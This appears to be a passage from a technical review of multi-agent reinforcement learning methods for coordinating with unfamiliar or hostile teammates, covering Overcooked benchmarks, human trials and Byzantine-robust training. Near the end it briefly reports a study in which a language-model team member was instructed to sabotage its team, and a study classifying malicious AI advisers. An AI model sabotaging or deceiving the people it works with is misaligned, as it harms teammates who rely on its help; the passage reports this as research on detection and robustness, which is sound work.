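Most of the gain came from generating a wide range of partners. Selecting them by variance added only 4.4 points, while the standard deviations of the last two scores were 11 and 8. Some test partners moved at random or stood still, which probably favoured an agent that had trained with noisy partners. The comparison did not include ROTATE, which was tested with different teammates, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

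UPD can choose a kitchen and a partner together. In tests on small kitchens, agents trained this way averaged 58.9, compared with 49.9 for agents trained with randomly chosen kitchens and partners. The 2026 version by Ruhdorfer and colleagues also reports strong results in Level-Based Foraging.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, they tested their agents with people. Twelve participants played 144 games in three kitchens, 36 with each of four agents. The UPD agent scored significantly higher than those trained by self-play, MEP and E3T, and participants found it less frustrating and better at adapting. The study was small, but it showed a problem with relying on artificial partners, because MEP and E3T ranked differently with people than with programs.

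## Human-like partners and varied tasks in place of a free adversary

A teammate can be competent and still behave unlike anyone the ego agent will meet. ROTATE trains its teammates from random weights and rewards them for being hard to work with, so nothing in their training favours human habits. One response is to let the adversary choose only among partners that behave plausibly. Another is to drop the adversary and train the agent with many partners, or in many kitchens, in the hope that it can then work with an unfamiliar partner.

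### A generative model of partners

Confining an adversary to plausible partners requires a supply of them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, provide one. Their method, GAMMA, trains a network to imitate many players at once. One half of the network, the encoder, turns a recorded game into a *code* of 16 numbers that summarises how the player behaved. The other half, the decoder, takes a code and the player's game so far and gives the probability of each next action. Training maximizes

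accuracy of the predicted actions − β × distance of the codes from a standard bell curve

The second term keeps the codes in a known region, so a code drawn at random after training usually produces a sensible cook. A code between those of two recorded players should produce a cook that mixes their habits. The ego agent practises with a newly drawn partner in every game.

The recorded games can come from people or from other agents. Liang and colleagues trained separate models for fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and MEP, which rewards a population for varied actions, each on games between that method's agents. They trained another model on a few dozen human games. For the final version, they adjusted the MEP model to the human games and drew codes from near the average human code.

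They tested the resulting ego agents with 80 people in 60-second games. One kitchen was the original with a central counter. The other was a new version in which cooks can also use tomatoes, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. These are the average scores with people:

| Source of practice partners | Central counter: directly | Central counter: through the model | With tomatoes: directly | With tomatoes: through the model |
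|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP adjusted to human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The model helped most with the weakest set of partners. The gain for MEP in the original kitchen was within the noise, and so was the loss for human games in the tomato kitchen. The paper's text says the adjusted version beat the best competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in its table show leads of only about 20% and 9%. The 9% lead, over an agent trained with a simple imitation of people, was not statistically significant.

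CoMeDi's low scores with tomatoes show how the model can fail. An onion cook and a tomato cook working together can leave the kitchen in a state where no soup can be made. Mixed play rewards a team for recovering from situations that two teams created together, so it discourages a population that contains both kinds of cook. None of the CoMeDi agents used tomatoes, so the model trained on their games couldn't produce a partner who did, a failure Liang and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out".

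### Searching the model for weaknesses

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so the ego agent spends much of its time with cooks it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, let an adversary pick the codes instead. Their method, GOAT, repeats four steps:

1. **Pick a code.** The adversary receives 16 random numbers and turns them into a code.
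2. **Produce a partner.** The decoder turns the code into a policy P. Its weights stay frozen throughout.
3. **Play two games.** P plays once with a copy of itself and once with the ego agent.
4. **Train both sides.** The adversary learns to raise the difference between the two scores, and the ego agent learns to lower it.

The objective is therefore

min over ego of [max over codes of U(P, P) − U(ego, P)]

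The adversary can only choose among partners that the decoder already produces. It never changes the decoder, so rewarding it for low scores cannot teach a partner to sabotage. A decoder may behave oddly when it receives a code unlike any in its training, so Chaudhary and colleagues penalize unusual codes and set hard limits on them.

The difference between the scores estimates cooperative regret, but uses a copy of the partner in place of its best possible partner. Suppose the decoder can produce these four cooks:

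| Partner | With a copy of itself | With its best partner | With the ego agent | GOAT's estimate | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Moves clockwise | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Moves counterclockwise | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Only fetches onions | 0 | 100 | 40 | −40 | 60 |

GOAT's adversary rightly picks the cook who moves counterclockwise, whereas an adversary that minimized the ego agent's score would pick the one who stands still. But GOAT's adversary ranks the onion fetcher last because two onion fetchers never deliver a soup, even though an onion fetcher could score 100 with a partner who did the rest of the work. GOAT therefore tends to pass over people who rely on a teammate to do part of the job.

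Chaudhary and colleagues tested the cruder objective with the same frozen decoder in the tomato kitchen. The adversary settled on one small region of codes, including one for a partner that stood still in a corner, and the resulting ego agent did worse than GOAT's when paired with an agent that imitated a person. A frozen decoder therefore does not guarantee useful partners. With the regret objective, the adversary moved between regions of codes during training, presumably as the ego agent learned to handle each kind of partner.

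In the trial with people, 40 participants each played one game with each of six agents. In the kitchen with tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA. Both methods used partner models trained on MEP agents, so this is fairly direct evidence that adversarial search can beat random sampling. In the original kitchen, GOAT did not differ significantly from either GAMMA or MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. But the version of GAMMA adjusted to human games, which they left out of their trial, had scored 10 points more than the ordinary version in that kitchen in the earlier trial. Participants found GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents.

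Some of the reported p-values are hard to believe. One is about 10⁻¹⁸¹, which a t-test on at most 40 games per agent could not realistically produce. The test may have counted parts of a game as separate results, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

GOAT's partners are less human-like than the method's motivation suggests, because in Overcooked the partner model learned from games between MEP agents, not people. A "plausible" partner therefore resembles agents trained to cooperate. If those agents never use tomatoes, the adversary cannot find a partner who does, and if some of them sabotage strangers, the model may learn to imitate that. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough data to train the partner model well.

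It is also unclear how much it helps to give training partners human-like limits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compares an agent trained with cognitively limited partners to agents trained by fictitious co-play and another population method. When tested with partners from families that neither agent in a comparison had trained with, the agents' differences were too small to distinguish from zero. All those test partners were programs, though, and training with human-like partners might matter more when the agent works with people.

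### Many partners and no adversary

Fictitious co-play, introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), is the standard method that relies on breadth. It has two stages:

1. **Build a pool.** Train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Save a copy of each from early, midway and late in its training.
2. **Train the ego agent.** Let it practise with partners drawn from the pool, whose policies stay frozen.

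Agents trained from different random starts can learn different conventions, and copies saved earlier in training serve as less skilled partners without extra training. Because the pool is frozen, the ego agent has to adapt to its partners.

The method does not search for conventions missing from the pool. If one training run in ten ends in a particular convention, a pool built from eight runs will miss it with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Some conventions are much rarer. In Blind Bandits, self-play almost always finds the easy solution, so more runs would mostly add copies of it.

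*PopGen* (2026) tests how much a variety of training partners helps when the training budget is fixed. Every pool contains eight partners, but some pools repeat the same few agents. Adding a fourth distinct agent improved the ego agent's performance with new partners by 34%, and larger sets of distinct agents also made it more robust. The sharp gain at four suggests that these kitchens need only a few types of partner.

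Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed along with their lever game, removes arbitrary conventions instead of collecting them. A *symmetry* is a way of relabelling parts of a game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. The agent trains with a copy of itself, but the program applies a random symmetry φ to the copy's policy:

maximise the average over φ of U(π, φ(π))

In the game with ten levers, nine give a reward of 1 and are interchangeable. If the agent always pulls one of the nine, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of them, so the two match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever gives 0.9 and has no equivalent, so relabelling doesn't change it and both players earn 0.9 by choosing it. Other-Play therefore learns to choose the tenth lever.

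In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play stops an agent from giving red hints a different private meaning from blue ones. It improved cross-play, and Hu and colleagues also reported better scores with people than self-play agents achieved, though they called those results preliminary. Agents can still learn incompatible conventions. One team might use colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to discard, while another does the reverse. Other-Play allows both because colours and ranks are not interchangeable. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, and few kitchens have any. For example, walking clockwise and counterclockwise are not equivalent if the pots are on one side.

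### One partner and a vast number of kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the task instead of the partner. In their method, *cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), an agent trains only with itself, but in a new kitchen every game. A route memorized in one kitchen doesn't help in the next, so the agent has to learn to find the pots, work out what the soup still needs and keep out of its partner's way.

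Their program builds each kitchen as follows:

1. Take the walls of one of the five original kitchens and remove everything else.
2. Place onions, plates, a pot and a serving counter where the cooks can reach them, then add a second set at random.
3. Place the cooks. If a wall divides the kitchen, put one on each side.
4. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time.
5. Discard the result if its objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen.

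The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps. The comparison agents trained for the same number of steps, but in a single kitchen, using self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T. E3T adds random moves to the partner's play and trains a network to predict the partner's actions.

In the five original kitchens, CEC averaged about 131 in cross-play, higher than all three, even though it had never trained in those exact kitchens and the other agents had. Training it for another 100 million steps in one kitchen raised its score there but lowered it in unfamiliar ones. In 100 new kitchens, agents from fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero.

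The test kitchens were not very new to CEC, though. Its training kitchens had the same walls as the five original test kitchens, and the 100 new test kitchens came from the same generator as the training kitchens. Jha and colleagues point out that high cross-play within one method can also mean that every training run learned the same convention, so they paired agents from different methods. They describe CEC as on a par with the methods that vary the partner in that test.

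The explanation in *OvercookedV2* may also account for CEC's success. An agent trained in millions of layouts encounters fewer unfamiliar situations, even if it learns nothing about other people's conventions.

Jha and colleagues tested their agents with 80 people, half in the ring and half in the kitchen with a central counter. CEC scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People nevertheless preferred CEC, rating it the most adaptive and least frustrating agent, and it bumped into them least often. The version of CEC with extra practice in the test kitchen received significantly better ratings than E3T. The researchers suggest that CEC adapts to people even when they play badly, which makes it pleasant to work with but means fewer soups get made.

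In the trial, training on varied tasks scored higher than one method of varying partners but lower than another, which had the advantage of training in the test kitchen. The trial therefore doesn't show that varied tasks are better than varied partners in general.

### Varying both

Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's random moves to CEC, and the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to the extra noise in training and suspect that the combination needs a larger network and more training time.

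*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) successfully combines varied partners with varied environments. Its method, CECP, first trains six CEC agents separately and saves early, middle and late copies of each, as in fictitious co-play. A new ego agent then practises with this pool in constantly changing kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next action, which depends partly on what its partner is about to do.

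The first test was a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the positions of the goals were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP. Varied tasks had not stopped separate CEC agents from forming incompatible conventions. The same was true in Overcooked, where some CEC agents in the pool preferred to go clockwise around the ring and others counterclockwise.

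In a trial with 73 people, CECP scored significantly higher than CEC, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and a method called PACE. Participants also rated it the most adaptive. This is the best evidence so far that varied partners are still useful when tasks are varied. But CECP also has the prediction task, without which its cross-play score clearly fell, and it takes much more training than CEC. Training six partners and an ego agent for 3 billion steps each takes 21 billion steps in total, compared with 3 billion for a single CEC agent.

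### Partners with consistent habits

CECP's pool was not especially varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Average disagreement over the five original kitchens was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. CECP's ego agent still did best with people. The varied kitchens may explain this, but a pool's usefulness may also depend on more than its variety.

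The researchers who developed LIPO make that argument directly. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, say that training partners must also be *specialists*, meaning that each one behaves in its own consistent way. Let X be some feature of a game, such as the direction in which a cook walks, and let H measure how unpredictable it is. Then

- diversity = H(X) over the whole pool
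- specialization = −(average H(X) for a single partner)

The two add up to the *mutual information* between X and the partner's identity, which is how much one reveals about the other. Three pools of cooks illustrate the difference, measured in bits:

| Pool | Diversity | Specialization | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone walks clockwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone picks a direction at random each game | 1 | −1 | 0 |
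| Half always walk clockwise, half counterclockwise | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two pools are equally diverse, but a cook's direction reveals which partner it is only in the last pool. An ego agent can learn to recognize such a partner and prepare for what it will do next. Noise may therefore be a poor substitute for real conventions, because a partner that moves randomly adds diversity but has no habits to learn.

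Charakorn and colleagues report that training teams to score badly when paired with each other's members produces diverse, specialized partners. But these partners are also overfit: they work well only with the partner they trained with, so an agent learns less than it should from practising with them. Mixed play reduces this problem but can make the partners less specialized.

Their solution is to train new partners that keep the distinctive behaviour of the old ones but depend less on one teammate. One version, SpecTRL, uses reinforcement learning, and another learns from examples. Ego agents trained with the new pools were more robust than those trained with the original pools. Since the new partners were meant to keep the old conventions, the improvement supports the claim that overfitting in the original pools had made the ego agents less robust. It is weaker evidence that specialization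 was necessary, because testing that would require pools that differ in specialization but are equally diverse and equally free of overfitting.

Even a pool of good specialists may not produce an adaptive agent. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained with many partners may settle on a single policy that does tolerably well with all of them. In their example game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gets 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing. He learns the number after each of the 16 rounds, so he could work out which signal Alice uses for each number. But a single Bob trained with a pool of Alices had more trouble adapting as the pool grew.

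Ni and colleagues instead group partners that play well together, train a separate ego policy for each group, and choose among these policies during the game by predicting the partner's intentions. This beat a single policy in Overcooked too, by a larger margin when the pool was larger. They attribute part of the apparent shortage of good partners to a failure to use the ones already in the pool.

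### What the trials with people can show

Four of the trials cover most of the methods in dispute, but each leaves out at least one strong competitor:

| Trial | People | Kitchens | Highest score | Notable methods left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Central counter, tomatoes | GAMMA adjusted to human games | E3T |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Central counter, tomatoes | GOAT with tomatoes, no clear winner without | E3T, GAMMA adjusted to human games |
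| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Central counter, ring | E3T | MEP, GAMMA |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Central counter, ring | CECP | E3T, GAMMA, GOAT |

The results do not combine into a single ranking. CECP and E3T each beat CEC, but nobody has compared CECP with E3T or GOAT in trials with people. The trials are also not independent, because Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques co-authored all four papers.

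None of the trials includes rational policy gradient or ROTATE. Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE only with programs that imitate people. CoMeDi is the only method in the table's trials that searches for incompatible teams, and its rank depends on the kitchen. It did well in its developers' own trial. In Liang and colleagues' trial, it scored twice as much as fictitious co-play in the original kitchen but less than fictitious co-play in the kitchen with tomatoes. There is therefore no direct evidence from people on whether an adversary should be rational, competent or restricted to a model of plausible partners.

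The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half of those in Liang and colleagues' trial described themselves as Overcooked novices, and their scores improved from game to game. The agents appeared in random order, so on average this improvement gave none of them an advantage. But a good score can mean that the person has learned to work around the agent, or has done most of the cooking alone. The ratings help to detect this. In Jha and colleagues' trial, the agent with the best ratings was not the one with the best scores.

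Jha et al. and Zhang et al. also used short games of 200 timesteps, and a soup takes 20 timesteps to cook once the pot is full. An agent that needs a few soups to learn its partner's habits has little time left to use that knowledge. These trials measure how well an agent initially plays with an unfamiliar partner, and may understate the benefit of methods that prepare it to adapt over a longer game.

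## Training for teammates that really are hostile

Restricting an adversary makes sense if future teammates will try to cooperate. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork usually assume they will, and *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes the field as covering only teammates whose goals never conflict. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) objects that people pursue different goals, so an agent should not treat everyone it meets as a potential collaborator.

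Security researchers have a stronger objection, which is that a team never learns how to respond to a saboteur if designers remove all saboteurs from training. In a team of robots, one may break down, or somebody may take control of it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, study this problem under the name *Byzantine failure*. One member may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible, and the others don't know which member it is or what it will do.

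An agent whose team might include a hostile member has to cooperate with honest strangers, limit the damage a hostile one can do, and tell the two apart. These aims can conflict, because working alone limits the damage but loses the help of honest partners. Hostile members are hard to identify because honest teammates also make mistakes. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to identify them. The model reads the answers and chat messages of three people and an AI adviser playing a trivia game, and classifies the adviser as malicious or normal. An adviser that is sometimes wrong because of its limitations counts as normal.

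### A hidden type for each teammate

In a *Bayesian game*, players have hidden *types* that affect how they behave. Here a teammate's type is either honest or hostile. The agent starts with a probability for each type, updates these probabilities as it watches the teammate, and picks the action that is best on average under the current ones.

Suppose an agent can watch its partner for a while and must then choose once between sharing a task and working alone:

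| | Honest partner | Hostile partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Share the task** | 10 | −10 |
| **Work alone** | 2 | 2 |

If the partner is honest with probability p, sharing earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This equals 2 when p is 0.6, so the agent should share above that probability and work alone below it.

Now suppose that 90% of partners are honest. Honest partners make a certain odd move 10% of the time, and hostile ones make it 60% of the time. After one odd move, the probability that the partner is honest is

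(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.6

| Odd moves in a row | Probability of honesty | Average from sharing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8 | Share |
| 1 | 60% | 2 | Either |
| 2 | 20% | −6 | Work alone |

Li and colleagues object that earlier methods rely only on the starting probabilities. An agent that did this here would always share and average 8. An agent that could identify every partner would share only with the honest ones and average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

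They prove that, against the worst possible adversary, a policy that uses updated beliefs eventually does at least as well as one that doesn't. But the proof applies only as time goes to infinity, when the belief has settled on the true type. In a short game, a hostile teammate may do its damage before then. The proof also depends on the two types behaving differently, so the agent can't learn to recognize a saboteur who imitates an honest teammate until the decisive moment.

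### Two earlier methods

In Li and colleagues' own method, an attacker takes over one agent for a whole game and learns to minimise the team's score, while the other agents learn to score well despite the attack. A separate network learns to use what each agent has seen to predict which one is hostile, and the agents use this prediction to choose their actions. The attacker learns faster than the other agents, so they always practise against an attack closely adapted to their current behaviour.

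Li and colleagues tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft II battle with four soldiers against three. In the battle, a hostile soldier could lure two members of an ordinary team away from the fight, leaving one soldier to face all three enemies. With the method, the honest soldiers concentrated their fire, and those with low health retreated while a healthier one shielded them. They report scores close to the maximum possible under attack, and no drop in score when all the soldiers were honest.

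*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROMANCE, which trains a team against a population of attackers. Each attacker chooses when to attack and which member to target, then forces that member to take the action its own network rates worst. ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers that do a lot of damage and differ in whom and when they attack, so that the team doesn't forget earlier attacks. It also limits the number of attacks per game so that the attacker cannot completely destroy the team. ROMANCE therefore prepares a team for occasional bad actions, a much milder threat than a member who is hostile throughout.

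### Attackers of different severity

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that training against the worst attacker is too narrow. A faulty robot, or an attacker with some other goal, may behave quite differently, and the team may not know how to respond. Their method, BATPAL, trains the team against several attackers that do different amounts of damage:

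1. **Train a reference team.** Ordinary cooperative training produces a team with a score of V_max. The worst attacker that controls one of its members lowers this score to V_min.
2. **Define severity.** An attacker's severity is the share of the possible damage that it does to the reference team:

   severity = (V_max − reference team's score under attack) / (V_max − V_min)

3. **Divide the range into levels.** The main experiments use four. In one StarCraft battle, V_max is 15.3 and V_min is 4, so the second level contains attackers that lower the reference team's score to between about 9.7 and 12.5.
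4. **Train an attacker for each level.** Each attacker learns to minimise the score of the team now in training, but its severity against the reference team has to stay within its level.
5. **Train the team.** The program picks either no attacker or an attacker of some level in control of some member. The team learns to score well, and a network with a memory learns to predict what the program picked. Each agent's policy receives this prediction. The attackers and the team keep learning together.

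An attacker in step 4 has to play with two teams, because its goal concerns the current team and its constraint concerns the reference team. If l and h are the lowest and highest reference scores that its level allows, it minimises

V_current − λ log(V_reference − l) − λ log(h − V_reference)

The two logarithmic terms add a penalty that grows without limit as the attacker approaches either edge of its level. An attacker outside the level learns only to return to it.

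Unlike the rationality and competence constraints, this one does not exclude any kind of sabotage, and its highest level includes the worst possible attacker. The constraint is meant to produce varied attackers. If two attackers lower the reference team's score by very different amounts, they must behave differently, much as incompatible teams must in LIPO's proof. But attackers that lower that score equally can also behave differently. For example, one might block a doorway while another wanders off. If both belong to the same level, BATPAL aims to train the team only against the more harmful one.

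The levels also limit the team's regret. Against an attacker in the lowest of four levels, the reference team loses at most a quarter of the range from V_max to V_min. A team trained for the worst attacker in that level must do at least as well, so its regret is also at most a quarter of the range. However, this guarantee assumes that the team has trained only for that level and that member, but in practice it has to work out what it is facing.

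Kazari and Dán's convergence proof covers only the training of one attacker against a fixed team. Under certain conditions, including a starting point inside the level, the attacker reaches a policy that small changes barely improve, though it may not be the most damaging attacker in its level. The proof also requires carefully chosen learning steps, which the practical version of BATPAL replaces with PPO's limit on the size of each update. No proof covers the team and attackers learning together, but the training curves flattened in all four main tasks.

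### Results with and without an attack

The main tests use a foraging task with five agents, a task called Spread with three agents, and two StarCraft battles with five and ten. At most one member is hostile. The table shows scores with no attack and against an attacker that minimises the team's reward and that none of the teams had met in training. The last column is for a team that trained against that attacker and knows it is there:

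| Task | Attack | Ordinary training | Li and colleagues | BATPAL | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | No | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Yes | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Spread | No | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Yes | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | No | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Yes | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | No | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
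| | Yes | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The StarCraft figures are shares of battles won. The others are rescaled, so a score of 0 does not mean that the team earned nothing. In foraging, a score of 0 appears to correspond to a reward of 0.40 and a score of 1 to a reward of 0.74, so BATPAL's 0.35 under attack is a reward of about 0.52, or 70% of the maximum.

Kazari and Dán tested every method against three attackers that were new to all of them, and BATPAL did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of attacker and task. Against attackers that the rival teams had trained with, BATPAL beat those teams in only 7 of 12 cases in the paper's results, although Kazari and Dán describe it as almost always beating them. In an additional StarCraft battle with eleven soldiers, BATPAL won 29% of games against the attacker from Li and colleagues' method, while the team trained by that method won 51%.

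The paper's claim of almost no regret also holds better in some tasks than in others. In the StarCraft battle with five agents, BATPAL won 52% of games against one of the new attackers, compared with 83% for a team that knew the attacker. The paper seems to use the same three new attackers against every team. It does not describe training a new attacker for a long time against the finished BATPAL team, the test that the defended versions of KataGo failed.

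The number of levels made a large difference in that battle. With three levels instead of four, BATPAL's win rate against the attacker in the table fell from 72% to 16%, below that of Li and colleagues' method. The other tasks were much less sensitive to the number of levels, but a developer would still have to test several settings. BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary team, slightly longer than the competing methods.

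Beliefs clearly helped in the same battle, as the win rate against that attacker was 33% without them. Surprisingly, it was only 34% when Kazari and Dán gave the team the attacker's true type instead of a prediction. They explain that a type describes how severe an attack is but not what the attacker does. The predicted probabilities may carry more information about the attacker's behaviour, which could help the team respond to an attack it has never seen.

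### The price of caution

BATPAL's scores without an attack suggest that a method can be robust without losing performance when there is no attack. Other robust methods did lose performance. In foraging without an attack, Li and colleagues' method scored 0.59, and two others scored 0.71 and 0.79. Li and colleagues had found no such loss in their own tests, which used a different foraging task.

But these scores come from agents playing with their training teammates. Kazari and Dán did not test them with honest strangers, so the results do not show whether a BATPAL team would cooperate with a newcomer who follows a different convention. BATPAL's training includes only one kind of honest teammate, so nothing trains the prediction network to recognize that an unfamiliar teammate may be harmless.

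Suppose some honest partners in the earlier example follow a different convention, in which the odd move is normal, and make it 60% of the time. An agent that doesn't know this convention sees two odd moves, concludes that the partner is probably hostile, and works alone, earning 2 instead of 10.

The agent can avoid this mistake if its model includes such partners. Suppose 60% of partners are honest and familiar, 30% are honest but follow the other convention, and 10% are hostile. After two odd moves, the probability of honesty is

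(0.6 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6²) / (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 0.6²) = 0.76

The agent now shares with the honest partner, but also with a hostile partner who makes the same two moves, because those moves no longer distinguish them. A designer could try this by adding teammates from a method such as CoMeDi or ROTATE to BATPAL's training and labelling them as honest. The agent would then need better evidence than unfamiliar behaviour to judge a teammate hostile.

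Teams of language models may face a similar trade-off. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams had to agree on a ranking in two survival exercises, one set on the Moon and one at sea. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's results were barely worse. They suspect that discussion dilutes any opinion far from the group's. This would protect a team from saboteurs, but it would also explain why the same teams make poor use of a member who knows the right answer.

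A broader study suggests that the conflict between cooperation and robustness depends on how serious the disturbance is. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Under mild disturbances, training settings that improved cooperation also made teams more robust, but this link weakened as disturbances grew. The strongest disturbance to actions mixed only 20% of another policy into one agent's behaviour, far less than a complete takeover. They also found that robustness to one kind of disturbance often did not carry over to another, and that letting agents share a network can reduce robustness. BATPAL's agents share a network, so separate networks might make them more robust.

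### When the others can manage without the saboteur

Training against a saboteur can only help if the remaining agents can affect the result. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, either cook can do this by making soup alone. But if a partner always plays the ruinous move E, the victim can't change the result.

Most tests of hostile teammates use tasks like that kitchen. In Li, Guo and colleagues' StarCraft battle, losing one soldier to the attacker still leaves three against three. Kazari and Dán also used BATPAL to train a team of ten to cope with three hostile members. Against attackers that minimised the team's reward, it won 32% of battles with two hostile members and none with three. The two other methods they tested also won none with three. BATPAL may have failed to find a good defence, or seven soldiers may be unable to win that battle while three others work against them.

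Coordinated attacks can also make the rest of the team less useful. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that first strikes one agent and then targets the teammates that come to help it. Teams trained against attacks on a single agent were vulnerable because their defence depended on those helpers.

A designer can check in advance whether a team can succeed without one member's help by making that member stand still and training the others around it. If the best team found this way still earns nothing, practice with saboteurs is unlikely to help, because a saboteur can always stand still.

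## Where the views disagree and what tests can settle

### Which partners an agent has to handle

A developer choosing between two finished agents can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether rational, competent, human-like or hostile partners count.

The robot chef that Wang, Nativi and colleagues describe makes a good test case. It cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Suppose two ego agents work in its kitchen. One always takes the shortest route. It scores 10 with ordinary cooks, but gets too close to the robot and scores 0. The other keeps its distance and scores 7 with both. A saboteur who blocks the serving counter all game holds either agent to 0. These are the agents' worst scores under each rule:

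| Partners that count | Shortest route | Keeps its distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 7 |
| Competent from the start of the game | 0 | 7 |
| Competent throughout the game | 10 | 7 |
| People who carry on cooking when someone comes close | 10 | 7 |
| Anyone, including saboteurs | 0 | 0 |

The robot can count as rational because a partner who stays away never triggers the stop, but it is not competent in the situations that the agent on the shortest route reaches.

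If a fraction f of future partners behave like the robot and the rest are ordinary cooks, the agent on the shortest route averages 10(1 − f). The cautious agent averages 7, so it is better when f is above 30%. A record of the partners that agents meet in a particular kitchen would show which agent is better there, but no test can settle the choice for every use, because a warehouse full of robots with safety stops has a different f from a family kitchen.

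It is easier to test whether a rational, competent or human-like adversary trains the best agent for a given set of partners. Researchers would train one agent under each restriction on the adversary, with the same network and amount of play, and then test every agent with the same partners, including people.

### Whether low cross-play shows a different strategy

Rival conventions, sabotage and unfamiliar situations all produce low cross-play scores. *OvercookedV2* illustrates the last of these with a game that requires no convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always identify the animal by checking whether the number is odd or even. Agents from ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners but failed with others. If there are ten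 buttons and Alice always presses the same one, Bob sees only two of the 20 bulbs in training. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

The literature contains the parts of a better test, though researchers rarely use them together. Suppose an agent from team A scores badly with a policy τ from team B. A developer can freeze τ and train a new partner with it from scratch. If the new partner also fails, τ probably spoils the game for everyone. A policy with a handshake would pass this test, because the new partner would learn the handshake. The developer therefore also has to train a partner from the situations that A and τ reached together, as ROTATE does when it measures competence. Finally, A can practise with its own teammate from those situations and then play with τ again. The expected scores are:

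| Why A and τ score badly | New partner, from the start | New partner, from A and τ's situations | A with τ, after the extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ blocks everyone | Low | Low | Low |
| τ sabotages after a missed handshake | High | Low | Low |
| Rival conventions | High | High | Low |
| A finds the situations unfamiliar | High | High | High |

*OvercookedV2* used a version of the extra practice. Ten agents played in every combination, and the program stored every tenth situation. Each agent then trained by self-play from situations drawn at random from this store, and the whole process ran ten times. Different agents never trained together, so they could not agree on conventions. These are the average scores:

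| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, extra situations | Cross-play, extra situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Separated cooks | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Central counter | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

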